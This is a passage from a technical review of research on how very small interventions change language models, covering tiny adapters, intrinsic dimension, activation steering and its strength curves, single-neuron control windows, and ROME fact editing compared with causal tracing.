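Morris and colleagues also have an argument for why reinforcement learning works with smaller adapters than supervised training does. If the model makes k attempts at a problem and receives a reward of 1 or 0 for each, the rewards carry at most k bits of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. For example, if 90% of attempts succeed, each reward carries about 0.47 bits on average. The model wrote the attempts itself, so without the rewards they contain nothing that would improve it.

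A demonstration contains far more information than a reward, but much of it is irrelevant. Supervised training adjusts the model to make every token of a worked solution more probable, including incidental wording and layout. It cannot separate these from the steps that matter, so a small adapter uses up its capacity on both. In reinforcement learning, a feature that does not affect correctness is about as common in successful attempts as in failed ones. Its influence therefore tends to cancel out over many attempts, while the influence of useful features accumulates.

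The limit of one bit per attempt cannot by itself explain why 13 numbers are enough. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the adapter can hold. The argument depends more on irrelevant features cancelling out.

For simplicity, the argument also assumes that the demonstrations are the model's own correct solutions, although the supervised runs used demonstrations from other sources. A closer test would train equally small adapters on correct solutions written by the model.

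### Larger models need smaller updates

If training mainly selects existing abilities, a more capable model should need a smaller update. Results from Morris and colleagues partly support this prediction. The table shows the share of the gain from full training that each adapter achieved, based on average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Numbers trained | Share of the full-training gain |
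|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 504 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 196 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 392 | 70% |

The 3B model needed 504 numbers to achieve about the same share that the 7B model achieved with 196. The mathematics model is as large as the 7B Instruct model and presumably has at least as much mathematical knowledge, but it achieved only 29% with 196 numbers, so size and knowledge cannot be the only factors. The two Instruct models were trained to follow instructions, which may leave less for a small adapter to correct.

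### How many independent changes a task requires

The idea that a few numbers can adapt a large model predates TinyLoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied a method that Li and colleagues had proposed for neural networks in general. It writes the trained weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of all the original weights, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over all the weights. Training changes only z. The intrinsic dimension, d₉₀, is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from training every weight.

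Aghajanyan and colleagues estimated a d₉₀ of 207 for RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, on MRPC, a task in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The 207 includes one trainable multiplier per layer. Without the multipliers, the estimate was 322. For a similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples, the estimate was 774.

A small random subspace is likely to contain good weights only if good weights are extremely plentiful. Similarly, in three-dimensional space, a random line will almost always cross a given plane but almost never cross a given line. A d₉₀ of 207 suggests that the task places only a few hundred independent conditions on the weights and leaves the remaining millions of dimensions largely free.

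The 90% threshold is less demanding than it sounds because it includes the accuracy expected from guessing. If full training reaches 85% on a yes-or-no task, the target is 76.5%, which is only about three quarters of the gain over the 50% expected from guessing. But a random projection is a crude way to search, so better-chosen directions might reach the target with fewer numbers.

Intrinsic dimension also depends on what the model has already learned. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured d₉₀ on six tasks after every 10,000 training steps. d₉₀ fell steadily during pre-training, even though the model had not trained on those tasks. Among existing models, larger ones tended to have a lower d₉₀, but models of the same size differed according to how they had been pre-trained. Both patterns resemble the later TinyLoRA results.

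Later work, including TinyLoRA, replaced random directions with better-chosen ones. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) finds a subspace for each task from the path the weights follow during ordinary training. Even when training is not restricted to a subspace, reinforcement learning seems to concentrate most of its useful effect in a single direction per weight matrix, although the whole update can have full rank. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that one rank-one component of the weight change is much larger than the others, whose sizes decrease slowly. It cites an earlier finding that this component accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning.

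A small number of trainable values also limits memorisation. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees about performance on new problems. A simple version of the reasoning counts the possible adapters. With N possible adapters and n training problems, training accuracy exceeds accuracy on new problems of the same kind, with 95% confidence, by at most

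√((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

For N = 2²⁰⁸ and n = 7,500, the limit is about 10 percentage points, so memorised answers cannot account for most of the 13-number adapter's success. For a model with billions of freely trained weights, the same formula gives a limit far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

### Directions that later layers already use

Intrinsic dimension concerns the number of changes a task requires. It does not explain how a change works inside the model. For steering, the usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis. If a concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, later layers can detect it by measuring how far the stream extends along that direction. A neuron with incoming weights r computes r·x from the stream x. After steering, it computes

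r·(x + αv) = r·x + α(r·v)

Adding one vector v therefore shifts the input of every later neuron whose weights align with it. Those neurons then perform the computation that normally follows when the concept is present, so the vector does not have to supply it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, demonstrated this in a small transformer trained only on lists of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had recovered the position of the pieces from its activations, but only with a nonlinear method. A linear readout of whether each square was black, white or empty never exceeded 75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues instead used a linear readout of whether each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which reached 99.6%.

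They then added the corresponding directions to the residual stream at every layer to make one piece change sides. If the intervention worked, the model's predictions would match the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the directions worked about as well as a more complex method that repeatedly adjusted the activations.

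Their result also shows why failing to find a direction for a concept is weak evidence that the model represents nothing like it linearly. The concept of "black" had no accurate linear readout, but a closely related concept did. Othello is far simpler than language, however, and the model does not always depend on the board representation, since late in a game it often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

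An intervention can have a nonlinear effect even when the readouts are linear, because later layers process those readouts nonlinearly. When Ernst and colleagues varied the strength of changes to individual neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, the correct answer's score changed nonlinearly. For pairs of neurons in different layers, the best result sometimes required a different strength for each neuron. A direction can therefore be a good place to intervene even if nobody can calculate the result by simple addition.

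### Why most small changes do nothing

Most directions do not align closely with anything that later layers measure. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/64 in size. A random vector therefore shifts any one neuron's input by about 1/64 as much as an equally long vector aligned with that neuron's weights. Small shifts across a model's many neurons could still add up, but trained models appear to suppress them.

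Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word and moved gradually from one prompt's activation to the other's. At that word, they replaced the residual stream after the first layer with A + α(B − A), where A and B are the two prompts' activations and α runs from 0 to 1. When the prompts needed different continuations, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. When the prompts were similar, such as two sentences ending in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate.

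Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions; other researchers call them activation plateaus. Models with random weights did not have them. In models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the jumps became sharper with training and with size. The output jumped only once between the two prompts, but hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign, so internal activity changed much more than the output curve shows. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

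*Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large build up over the layers, with each one flattening the response further. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks constant removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Small disturbances thus seem to fade as they pass through successive MLPs.

One theory of why training produces this behaviour is based on superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. In that case, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readouts of others. To compute reliably, the model has to suppress these small disturbances while still responding to real features.

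Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models treat likely feature directions differently from others. They rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and found the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. They compared directions for single concepts, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two. In their model, the response depends on

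w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ

where x₁ and x₂ are the distances moved along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2, a mixture is as effective as a single direction once the difference in sensitivity has been taken into account. If p is greater than 2, single directions have an advantage.

The median p was 2.30 for concept directions in Gemma 2 9B and about 2 for random directions. Averages of differences between unrelated activations also gave about 2, so the general shape of the activation data is unlikely to explain the higher value for concept directions. In five other models, p for concept directions was also above 2. It fell towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the concept directions towards random ones.

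The advantage is consistent but small. With two equally sensitive directions and p = 2.3, an even mixture has to move only about 5% further than a single direction to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true p is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's real features. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4. They acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus, such as a general robustness to disturbance or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards normal ones.

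Directions differ much more in overall sensitivity, by a factor of up to about 70 in one measurement. Such comparisons need care because moving one activation towards another also removes part of the original, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that this removal increases the effect. A fairer test moves an activation along the difference between two unrelated activations. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) used differences between real activations and found that, from the third layer of GPT-2 onwards, the model's loss was more sensitive to them than to random directions.

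Plateaus also dampen small changes along learned directions. This may be one reason the effective steering vectors in the study by Shih and colleagues had to be many times longer than natural changes. Even a well-aimed vector can need to be large to work. The plateau experiments usually disturb a single token at a single layer, so they do not show how much a model would dampen a weight edit that shifts every token at many layers.

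### Selection or new learning?

The selection of abilities the model already has best explains the small mathematics adapters, and a few numbers can be enough because such tasks have low intrinsic dimension. Directions already present in the model best explain steering, including the function vectors that make a model translate or name capitals without instructions. Super weights differ because removing one disrupts a signal that the whole model depends on, which gives no evidence about unused abilities.

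Comparing models can provide further evidence of selection. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a random fraction of a model's weights for 100 steps and dividing the model's score for a behaviour by the score from training all the weights. The method repeats this procedure on control models of similar size that are thought to lack the behaviour. If the target model needs a much smaller fraction than the controls, it probably had the behaviour already.

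The mathematics results cannot settle whether tiny adapters only select existing abilities. A more direct test would use facts that cannot have appeared in pre-training. A researcher could invent some people, give each a random ten-digit number, and train a tiny adapter to recall them. Each number contains about 33 bits of information, so a 208-bit adapter could store six at most. If it could not learn even one, that would suggest that such adapters only select existing abilities. The storage limit depends on the update's size in bits, not on its rank. A rank-one edit to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix uses 8,192 numbers, which at 16 bits each could in principle store nearly 4,000 of these facts.

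## How does behaviour change as an intervention is made stronger?

Most measurements of how effects grow with strength come from steering, because a researcher can simply multiply the steering vector by a larger number α and rerun the model without further training. Typically, a weak vector makes no visible difference, a stronger one produces the target behaviour, and a still stronger one makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense.

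### From no effect to nonsense

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) multiplied vectors for a range of personas by coefficients from 1 to 20 and used automated judges to score the answers. The trait became more pronounced at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell as the coefficient rose, approaching zero at the largest values. Only a minority of traits, mostly related to format and style, benefited from stronger steering.

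Coherence can fall quickly as steering gets stronger. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and counted coherent answers to 313 prompts. It found 63 (20%) at a strength of 3 and only four at a strength of 5. The worst outputs repeated markers or contained almost no text. The paper tested only five strengths, too few to show whether the decline is abrupt, and does not claim that it is.

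Less coherent answers are less accurate. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steered Llama models answered 30% to 35% of questions correctly when their coherence score was near 1, and 70% to 90% when it was 5. The paper concludes that steering strong enough to garble the text also damages the reasoning behind it. However, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3, and difficult questions could have lowered both.

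The strengths that steer a model best may already make its text less coherent. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model's prose between calm and stormy registers, trying eight strengths at each of 28 layers, with the added vector 5% to 50% as long as the average residual stream vector. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence declined as strength rose. Steering from calm to stormy was easier than steering back, so a vector and its reverse can have different response curves.

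A sweep can also end before the model's output becomes incoherent. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* tested a Llama model on questions with a tempting wrong answer. As the steering strength α went from 5 to −5, the share of tempting answers rose steadily from 31% to 69%, and no output was incoherent.

### Equal steps in log-odds

The flat start of the curve may be partly due to how probabilities work. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, each typical or untypical of some personality. They varied the strength of a steering vector and the number of example answers in the prompt. They propose that the model assigns a probability to each personality. The examples act as evidence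 for one of them, and steering changes how probable that personality is before the examples are taken into account.

Under this account, both interventions add to the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Suppose p starts at 1.8%, which is a log-odds of −4, and each step in strength adds 2. Then p rises to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The steps are equal in log-odds, but the middle two each add 38 percentage points, while the first and last add only about 10. If p had started at 0.005%, the first step would have raised it to about 0.04%, a change too small to notice by reading the model's answers.

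Because the two effects add, a vector too weak to change the model's answer on its own can do so when the prompt also pushes towards the same answer. At strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The formula covers only the choice between "yes" and "no", not the breakdown of text at high strength.

### A theory of steering strength

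*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) extends the analysis to a whole vocabulary. It uses a simplified model with no layers, which assigns each context a vector h and uses a matrix W to turn h into a score for every token. The vocabulary is split into separate groups, one per concept, and each context contains tokens from only one group. A token is more probable after a context from its own group than after a context from any other group. The theory assumes that the model has learned all these probabilities exactly.

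The steering vector v is the usual difference of averages, here between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. Scores depend linearly on h, so adding αv to h adds α·M(z) to the score of token z. Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the first set of contexts minus its average after the second. The steered probabilities are therefore

p_α(z) = p₀(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) e^(αM(z′))

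where p₀ is the original probability and the sum runs over all tokens. With only two tokens, this formula reduces to equal steps in log-odds. With three, something new happens. Suppose a vector for joy gives "joyful" an M of 2, "happy" an M of 1 and "table" an M of 0.

| Strength α | "joyful" | "happy" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
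| 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 5.7% | 0.4% |

The probability of "happy" rises to about 32% and then falls, even though the word expresses the target concept. A token gains probability only while its M exceeds the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As the strength α grows, that average rises until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of nearly every token has a single peak like this, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens within it. This leaves a range of strengths in which words for the target concept are favoured but probability is not yet concentrated on a few of them. The peaks also shift with the context, so the best strength differs between prompts.

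The probability of the target concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve. According to the paper's text, the probabilities of certain other concepts return to their original values at extreme strengths, but under its formula they go to zero, as the equation above also implies.

The third result concerns cross-entropy, the average of −ln p for the token that actually comes next, which is the quantity that training minimises. For small α, it rises by

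½α² × (the average variance of M)

where the variance is taken over the tokens that could follow each context. There is no term in α alone, so doubling a small strength quadruples the damage. In this setting, the rise in cross-entropy equals the average KL divergence of the steered model from the original.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always degrades overall performance. This conclusion depends largely on their assumption that the model has learned perfectly, since any change to a perfect predictor makes it worse. A real model makes errors, and steering could correct some of them.

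### Predictions and real models

Real transformers also normalise the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard length before each block reads it, so doubling the stream barely changes what the next block receives. Adding a very large αv makes the stream point almost exactly along v. Later blocks read inputs of standard length, so their updates stay bounded and cannot outweigh αv. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then approaches what v alone would give, whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy therefore levels off, whereas in the simplified model it would keep rising.

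The theory was tested on 11 models, from a one-layer transformer with nine million weights to Qwen3 8B, and on 12 concepts, including joy, lying and mathematics. Its prediction for cross-entropy held up best. In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U-shaped curve around an intervention strength of α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths.

The probabilities of most plotted tokens rose and then fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. At α = 200, steering towards joy made words such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" most probable, and steering towards medicine did the same for "cardiovascular". The plots follow only the tokens that were most probable at α = 200, so they do not show how common this rise and fall is across the vocabulary. According to the theory, the tokens with the highest M should become the most probable. This held for steering at the last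 layer but not generally at intermediate ones.

Support for the S-shaped concept curve was weaker. The curve appeared more often than not, but was less clear for harder concepts such as lying and for steering in early layers. Some irregularities came from the measurement. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve had an early bump because the judge model counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of the bump.

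In the main tests, the judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A model repeating "happiness" would therefore get full marks for joy. This probably explains why the concept curves stay high at strengths where the trait scores in *What Can We Actually Steer?* have already fallen.

### The control window for a single neuron

The theory does not predict the strength at which a real model will break down. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) tries to predict this for the simplest kind of steering, which adds the outgoing weights of one MLP neuron to the residual stream. The paper is a preprint by a single author at Palo Alto Networks, a security company.

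Let r be the length of the residual stream at the chosen layer, v the length of the neuron's column of outgoing weights, and t the dose, meaning the number of times the column is added. The column is usually almost perpendicular to the stream before the intervention, so adding a vector of length tv gives a new stream of length about √(r² + t²v²), by Pythagoras' theorem.

Normalisation removes this length and leaves the direction. Liu therefore describes the effect of a dose by the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the new stream and the neuron's column:

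alignment = tv / √(r² + t²v²) = g / √(1 + g²), where g = t/B and B = r/v

The budget B is the dose at which the added vector is as long as the residual stream vector. Alignment, the cosine between the added vector and the stream after the addition, is 0 at zero dose, 0.71 at B, and approaches 1 as the dose grows. Measurements in six models matched this curve to within 0.02. The match confirms little more than that the added vector is perpendicular to the original stream, because the rest of the curve follows from geometry.

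The behaviour changes only once the model reaches a minimum alignment, called the trigger. The model's output collapses at a second threshold, the ceiling, which can be above or below the trigger. Liu's control-window law states that a neuron can control a behaviour coherently only if the trigger is below the ceiling. As Liu acknowledges, this is close to a definition. The law is testable only if someone can predict both thresholds in advance.

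Suppose the stream has length 100 and the column length 2, so the budget B is 50. A trigger of 0.3 requires g = 0.3/√(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.314, or a dose of about 16. In most models, the output collapses at roughly 1.5 times the budget, which is a dose of 75 and an alignment of 0.83, so any dose between 16 and 75 should work. In Gemma 3 4B, the output collapses at 0.31 times the budget, where the alignment is only about 0.296, so no dose changes the behaviour before the output collapses.

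The gap between 0.296 and 0.3 is far too small to be conclusive for Gemma, but there is a second obstacle. Gemma also normalises the output of each MLP before adding it to the stream, so alignment never exceeded 0.19, however far Liu raised a neuron's own activation. Adding the column directly to the stream avoids this cap and can raise alignment to 0.9, but the text collapses long before alignment gets that high.

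The derivation omits one effect of the residual stream's length. Later blocks add updates of limited size, which change the direction of a long residual stream less than that of a short one. A large intervention therefore changes the stream's direction and also weakens the influence of later blocks. The limit proved by Taimeskhanov and colleagues depends on this weakening.

### Where collapse and control begin

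Liu measured collapse by adding the columns of randomly chosen neurons and checking the output for repetition. The collapse coefficient is the dose at collapse divided by B. Its average ranged from 1.37 to 1.79 across seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, but was 0.31 for Gemma. In most of the models, the coefficients for individual neurons varied by about 30% around the model's average.

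Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its residual stream, where a single dimension accounts for nearly all the length. If a stream of length 100 has one coordinate of 98, the other coordinates have a combined length of only about 20. An added vector of length 31 would be longer than those other coordinates combined, though it is less than a third as long as the whole stream. Among the other models, concentration is a poor predictor of the coefficient. Phi-3.5-mini also has a fairly concentrated stream, but its coefficient is 1.38.

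Triggers are harder to predict. Liu found three neurons that switch a model between harmless alternatives:

| Effect | Model | Trigger | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Chinese instead of English | Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Multiplies instead of adding | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Multiplies instead of adding | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.84 |

A program can check whether the answer in the arithmetic cases is the sum or the product, so these cases don't need a judge. Intervening on the language neuron switched the model's answers to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, and it still worked when the prompt included an instruction to answer in English. Intervening on random neurons at matched strengths did not have this effect.

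The strength needed to trigger a behaviour depends partly on how many tokens the model generates. Near the lower edge of its window, the language switch took 96 tokens to appear at an alignment of 0.20 but appeared at the first token at 0.28. The arithmetic switch in Llama never appeared within the first six tokens at any dose. The strength needed also varies between behaviours. Another neuron makes Qwen3.5-2B declare every simple sum "mathematically impossible", but only at an alignment of about 0.6.

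Many behaviours may have no controlling neuron. Liu searched 1,200 neurons for one that would make Llama answer in JSON, a structured data format, and another 1,200 for one that would reverse the order of a sorted list, but found neither. In a further search, some neurons made the model begin with the opening brace of a JSON answer, but none produced valid JSON for most prompts.

Liu also tried to predict triggers from the model's response to doses too small to change its behaviour, but known controlling neurons responded much like random neurons in the same layers. Liu takes this to suggest that control involves crossing a boundary inside the network, with little warning. Bigelow and colleagues would expect small doses to shift the log-odds steadily even while the text stays the same. Liu did not measure the gap between the competing tokens' scores in that experiment, so the result does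 not show which account is right.

### Testing the law on new neurons

For the main test, Liu recorded predictions for 15 new neurons in five models before changing any of the neurons. All 15 affect refusal, and Liu generally finds narrower windows for refusal than for switches of language or arithmetic. The test therefore provides little evidence about these harmless cases.

The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), and by about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the layers. A small error in alignment can mean a large error in dose, because the alignment curve flattens as the dose grows. In the worked example, if the true ceiling were 0.69 instead of 0.83, the collapse dose would fall from 75 to about 48.

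Liu also used the law to predict whether each of the 15 neurons could control the behaviour coherently, and was right for 11. Ten of the neurons could, so predicting "yes" every time would have been right for 10. The law correctly predicted two failures, both in Gemma, but missed all three in other models. Predicting "no" for Gemma and "yes" for every other model would have been right for 12.

The trigger is the weak point, because Liu could not derive it from the weights. Liu assumed a value based on the type of behaviour and the depth of the layer, which was 0.45 for nearly every neuron, but the measured triggers ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. Two of the missed failures were in the final layers, where no dose that kept the output coherent changed the behaviour, perhaps because too few layers remained to act on the change.

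One neuron initially seemed to contradict the law because it controlled the behaviour even though its measured trigger (0.67) was above its ceiling (0.57). Liu measured it again and found that the collapse had occurred only when the column was subtracted or added in the direction that did not produce the behaviour. In the effective direction, the trigger was about 0.40 and the ceiling at least 0.85. The correction is reasonable, but Liu made it after the result was known.

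Liu suggests that the same law covers steering vectors and weight edits, since these also change the direction of a normalised stream, but nobody has yet tested it on them in this way.

### How wide is the usable range?

The window between trigger and ceiling may overstate the range of useful strengths, because text deteriorates well before it becomes repetitive. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* measured this by steering the neuron in Qwen3.5-4B that makes a chat character more distant. Three other models rated the replies from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back). The average rating was about 1.1 without steering, between 2.6 and 3.0 at a dose of 0.3, and between 3.1 and 3.3 at 0.4. At 0.5, the character stopped becoming more distant and its replies became vague.

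Doses in that study are fractions of the residual stream's length, the same scale as Liu's g. Liu gives a collapse coefficient of 1.65 for the same model, more than three times the dose at which these replies got worse. A random neuron used for comparison caused collapse at −0.5. The two studies measured the stream on different texts, and Liu's test for collapse detects repetition, so vague but fluent replies would pass it. A dose below a predicted ceiling may therefore still make replies worse.

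The same study tried four published recipes for steering with a single neuron, and none produced the intended style. One, called Partner, only inserted words such as "partner", and another made the output repetitive and incoherent. The study tried each recipe at only one strength, so some might have worked at another.

Ordinary steering vectors sometimes work well only within a narrow range of strengths and layers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used steering to restore honesty and compassion in models instructed to be deceptive or dismissive. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, adding a fixed vector at every token worked best at layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. For compassion, high strengths severely damaged coherence beyond layer 30. Small changes in layer or strength could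 undo much of the benefit.

Two other methods worked over a wider range of settings than adding a fixed vector did, possibly because a fixed vector also shifts tokens that need no correction. Both methods measure how far each token's activation extends along the honesty or compassion direction, and change only the activations that fall below a threshold. One moves them to a fixed target, and the other moves them further the more they fall short.

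Some directions that rarely steer a model at a fixed strength can steer it when the strength is set separately for each context. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports this for random directions and for single coordinates of the residual stream.

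## Does knowing where a computation happens show where to intervene?

Anyone who intervenes on a model has to choose where to intervene and how strongly. The natural approach is to find the component that carries out a computation (localisation) and change only that component. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on stored facts, where an edit often works just as well in layers that do not seem to hold the fact.

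### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, the model should continue with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, it records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
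3. In the restored run, it adds the noise again, but at one chosen token and layer it puts back the residual stream from the clean run.

The tracing effect is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises from the corrupted run to the restored run. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where restoration can recover the answer.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later carries the result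 to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting the fact

Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), based on this account. ROME treats the last matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. The activations of the MLP's neurons form a key k, and the output Wk is the value the memory returns. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME has to change W so that the key for "Space Needle" returns a new value, without changing the values returned for other keys.

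It obtains the key, k\*, by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of the name over 50 short random passages that end with the name. It finds the new value, v\*, by numerical optimisation, searching for an MLP output that makes "Paris" probable. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. The edit is then the rank-one update

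W' = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The column v\* − Wk\* is the correction, the difference between the wanted value and the current one. The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how much of the correction each input receives, and the denominator scales that amount so that k\* receives the full correction.

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, records how keys vary in ordinary text. Its inverse makes the edit respond weakly to patterns that many inputs share. Suppose keys have two uncorrelated entries, whose average squares in ordinary text are 100 and 1, and k\* is (1, 1). An unrelated input with the key (1, 0) then receives about 1% of the correction, compared with half if C were left out.

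In a test on 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning one layer achieved 99.6%, but this fell to 47.2% when the prompt was rephrased. On a harder set of false facts, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without changing answers about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, which of these layers holds a fact would matter little when editing it.

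### Tracing does not predict where edits succeed

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing only by averaging over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs at different depths and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. Their rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. For instance, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

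Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of editing it there was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average.

Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and that adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures are less decisive than they look, because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict.

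A broader comparison covered five editing problems: inserting a false answer, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, changing the answer to the one the model gives when noise hides the subject, and forcing the correct answer despite the noise. It tested four editing methods: ROME, the related method MEMIT, which spreads its change over several layers, and fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change, at either one layer or five. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing results added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing results and editing success was strongest for forcing the correct answer despite the noise, the problem most like tracing itself. Even for that problem, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

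The finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, with a different localisation method, and when success was measured on rephrased prompts. All the tests used short English statements and older models that are small by current standards. They also concern only the choice of layer. Tracing did help identify the subject's last token as important, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

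### Why an edit can work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model carries information about a fact is a different problem from finding where to edit that fact. Tracing measures where the information is in an unedited model, but an edit succeeds wherever new information can enter and still reach the output. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong enough addition at one layer may override what several others contribute.

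*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this account. They used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change the birthplace the model gives for Elon Musk from South Africa to Germany. They then converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the original model, "South" became the top token at layer 42, but in the edited model "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The edited model therefore seems to reach its answer by a different route. Tracing had pointed to layer 7 for this fact, and an edit there had similar results.

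Benz and colleagues also found that the layer identified by tracing depends on the prompt's wording. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few cases from a software demonstration, but if such variation is common, single-prompt tracing may be too unstable to predict much, regardless of how storage and editing are related.

### The dispute over dormant directions

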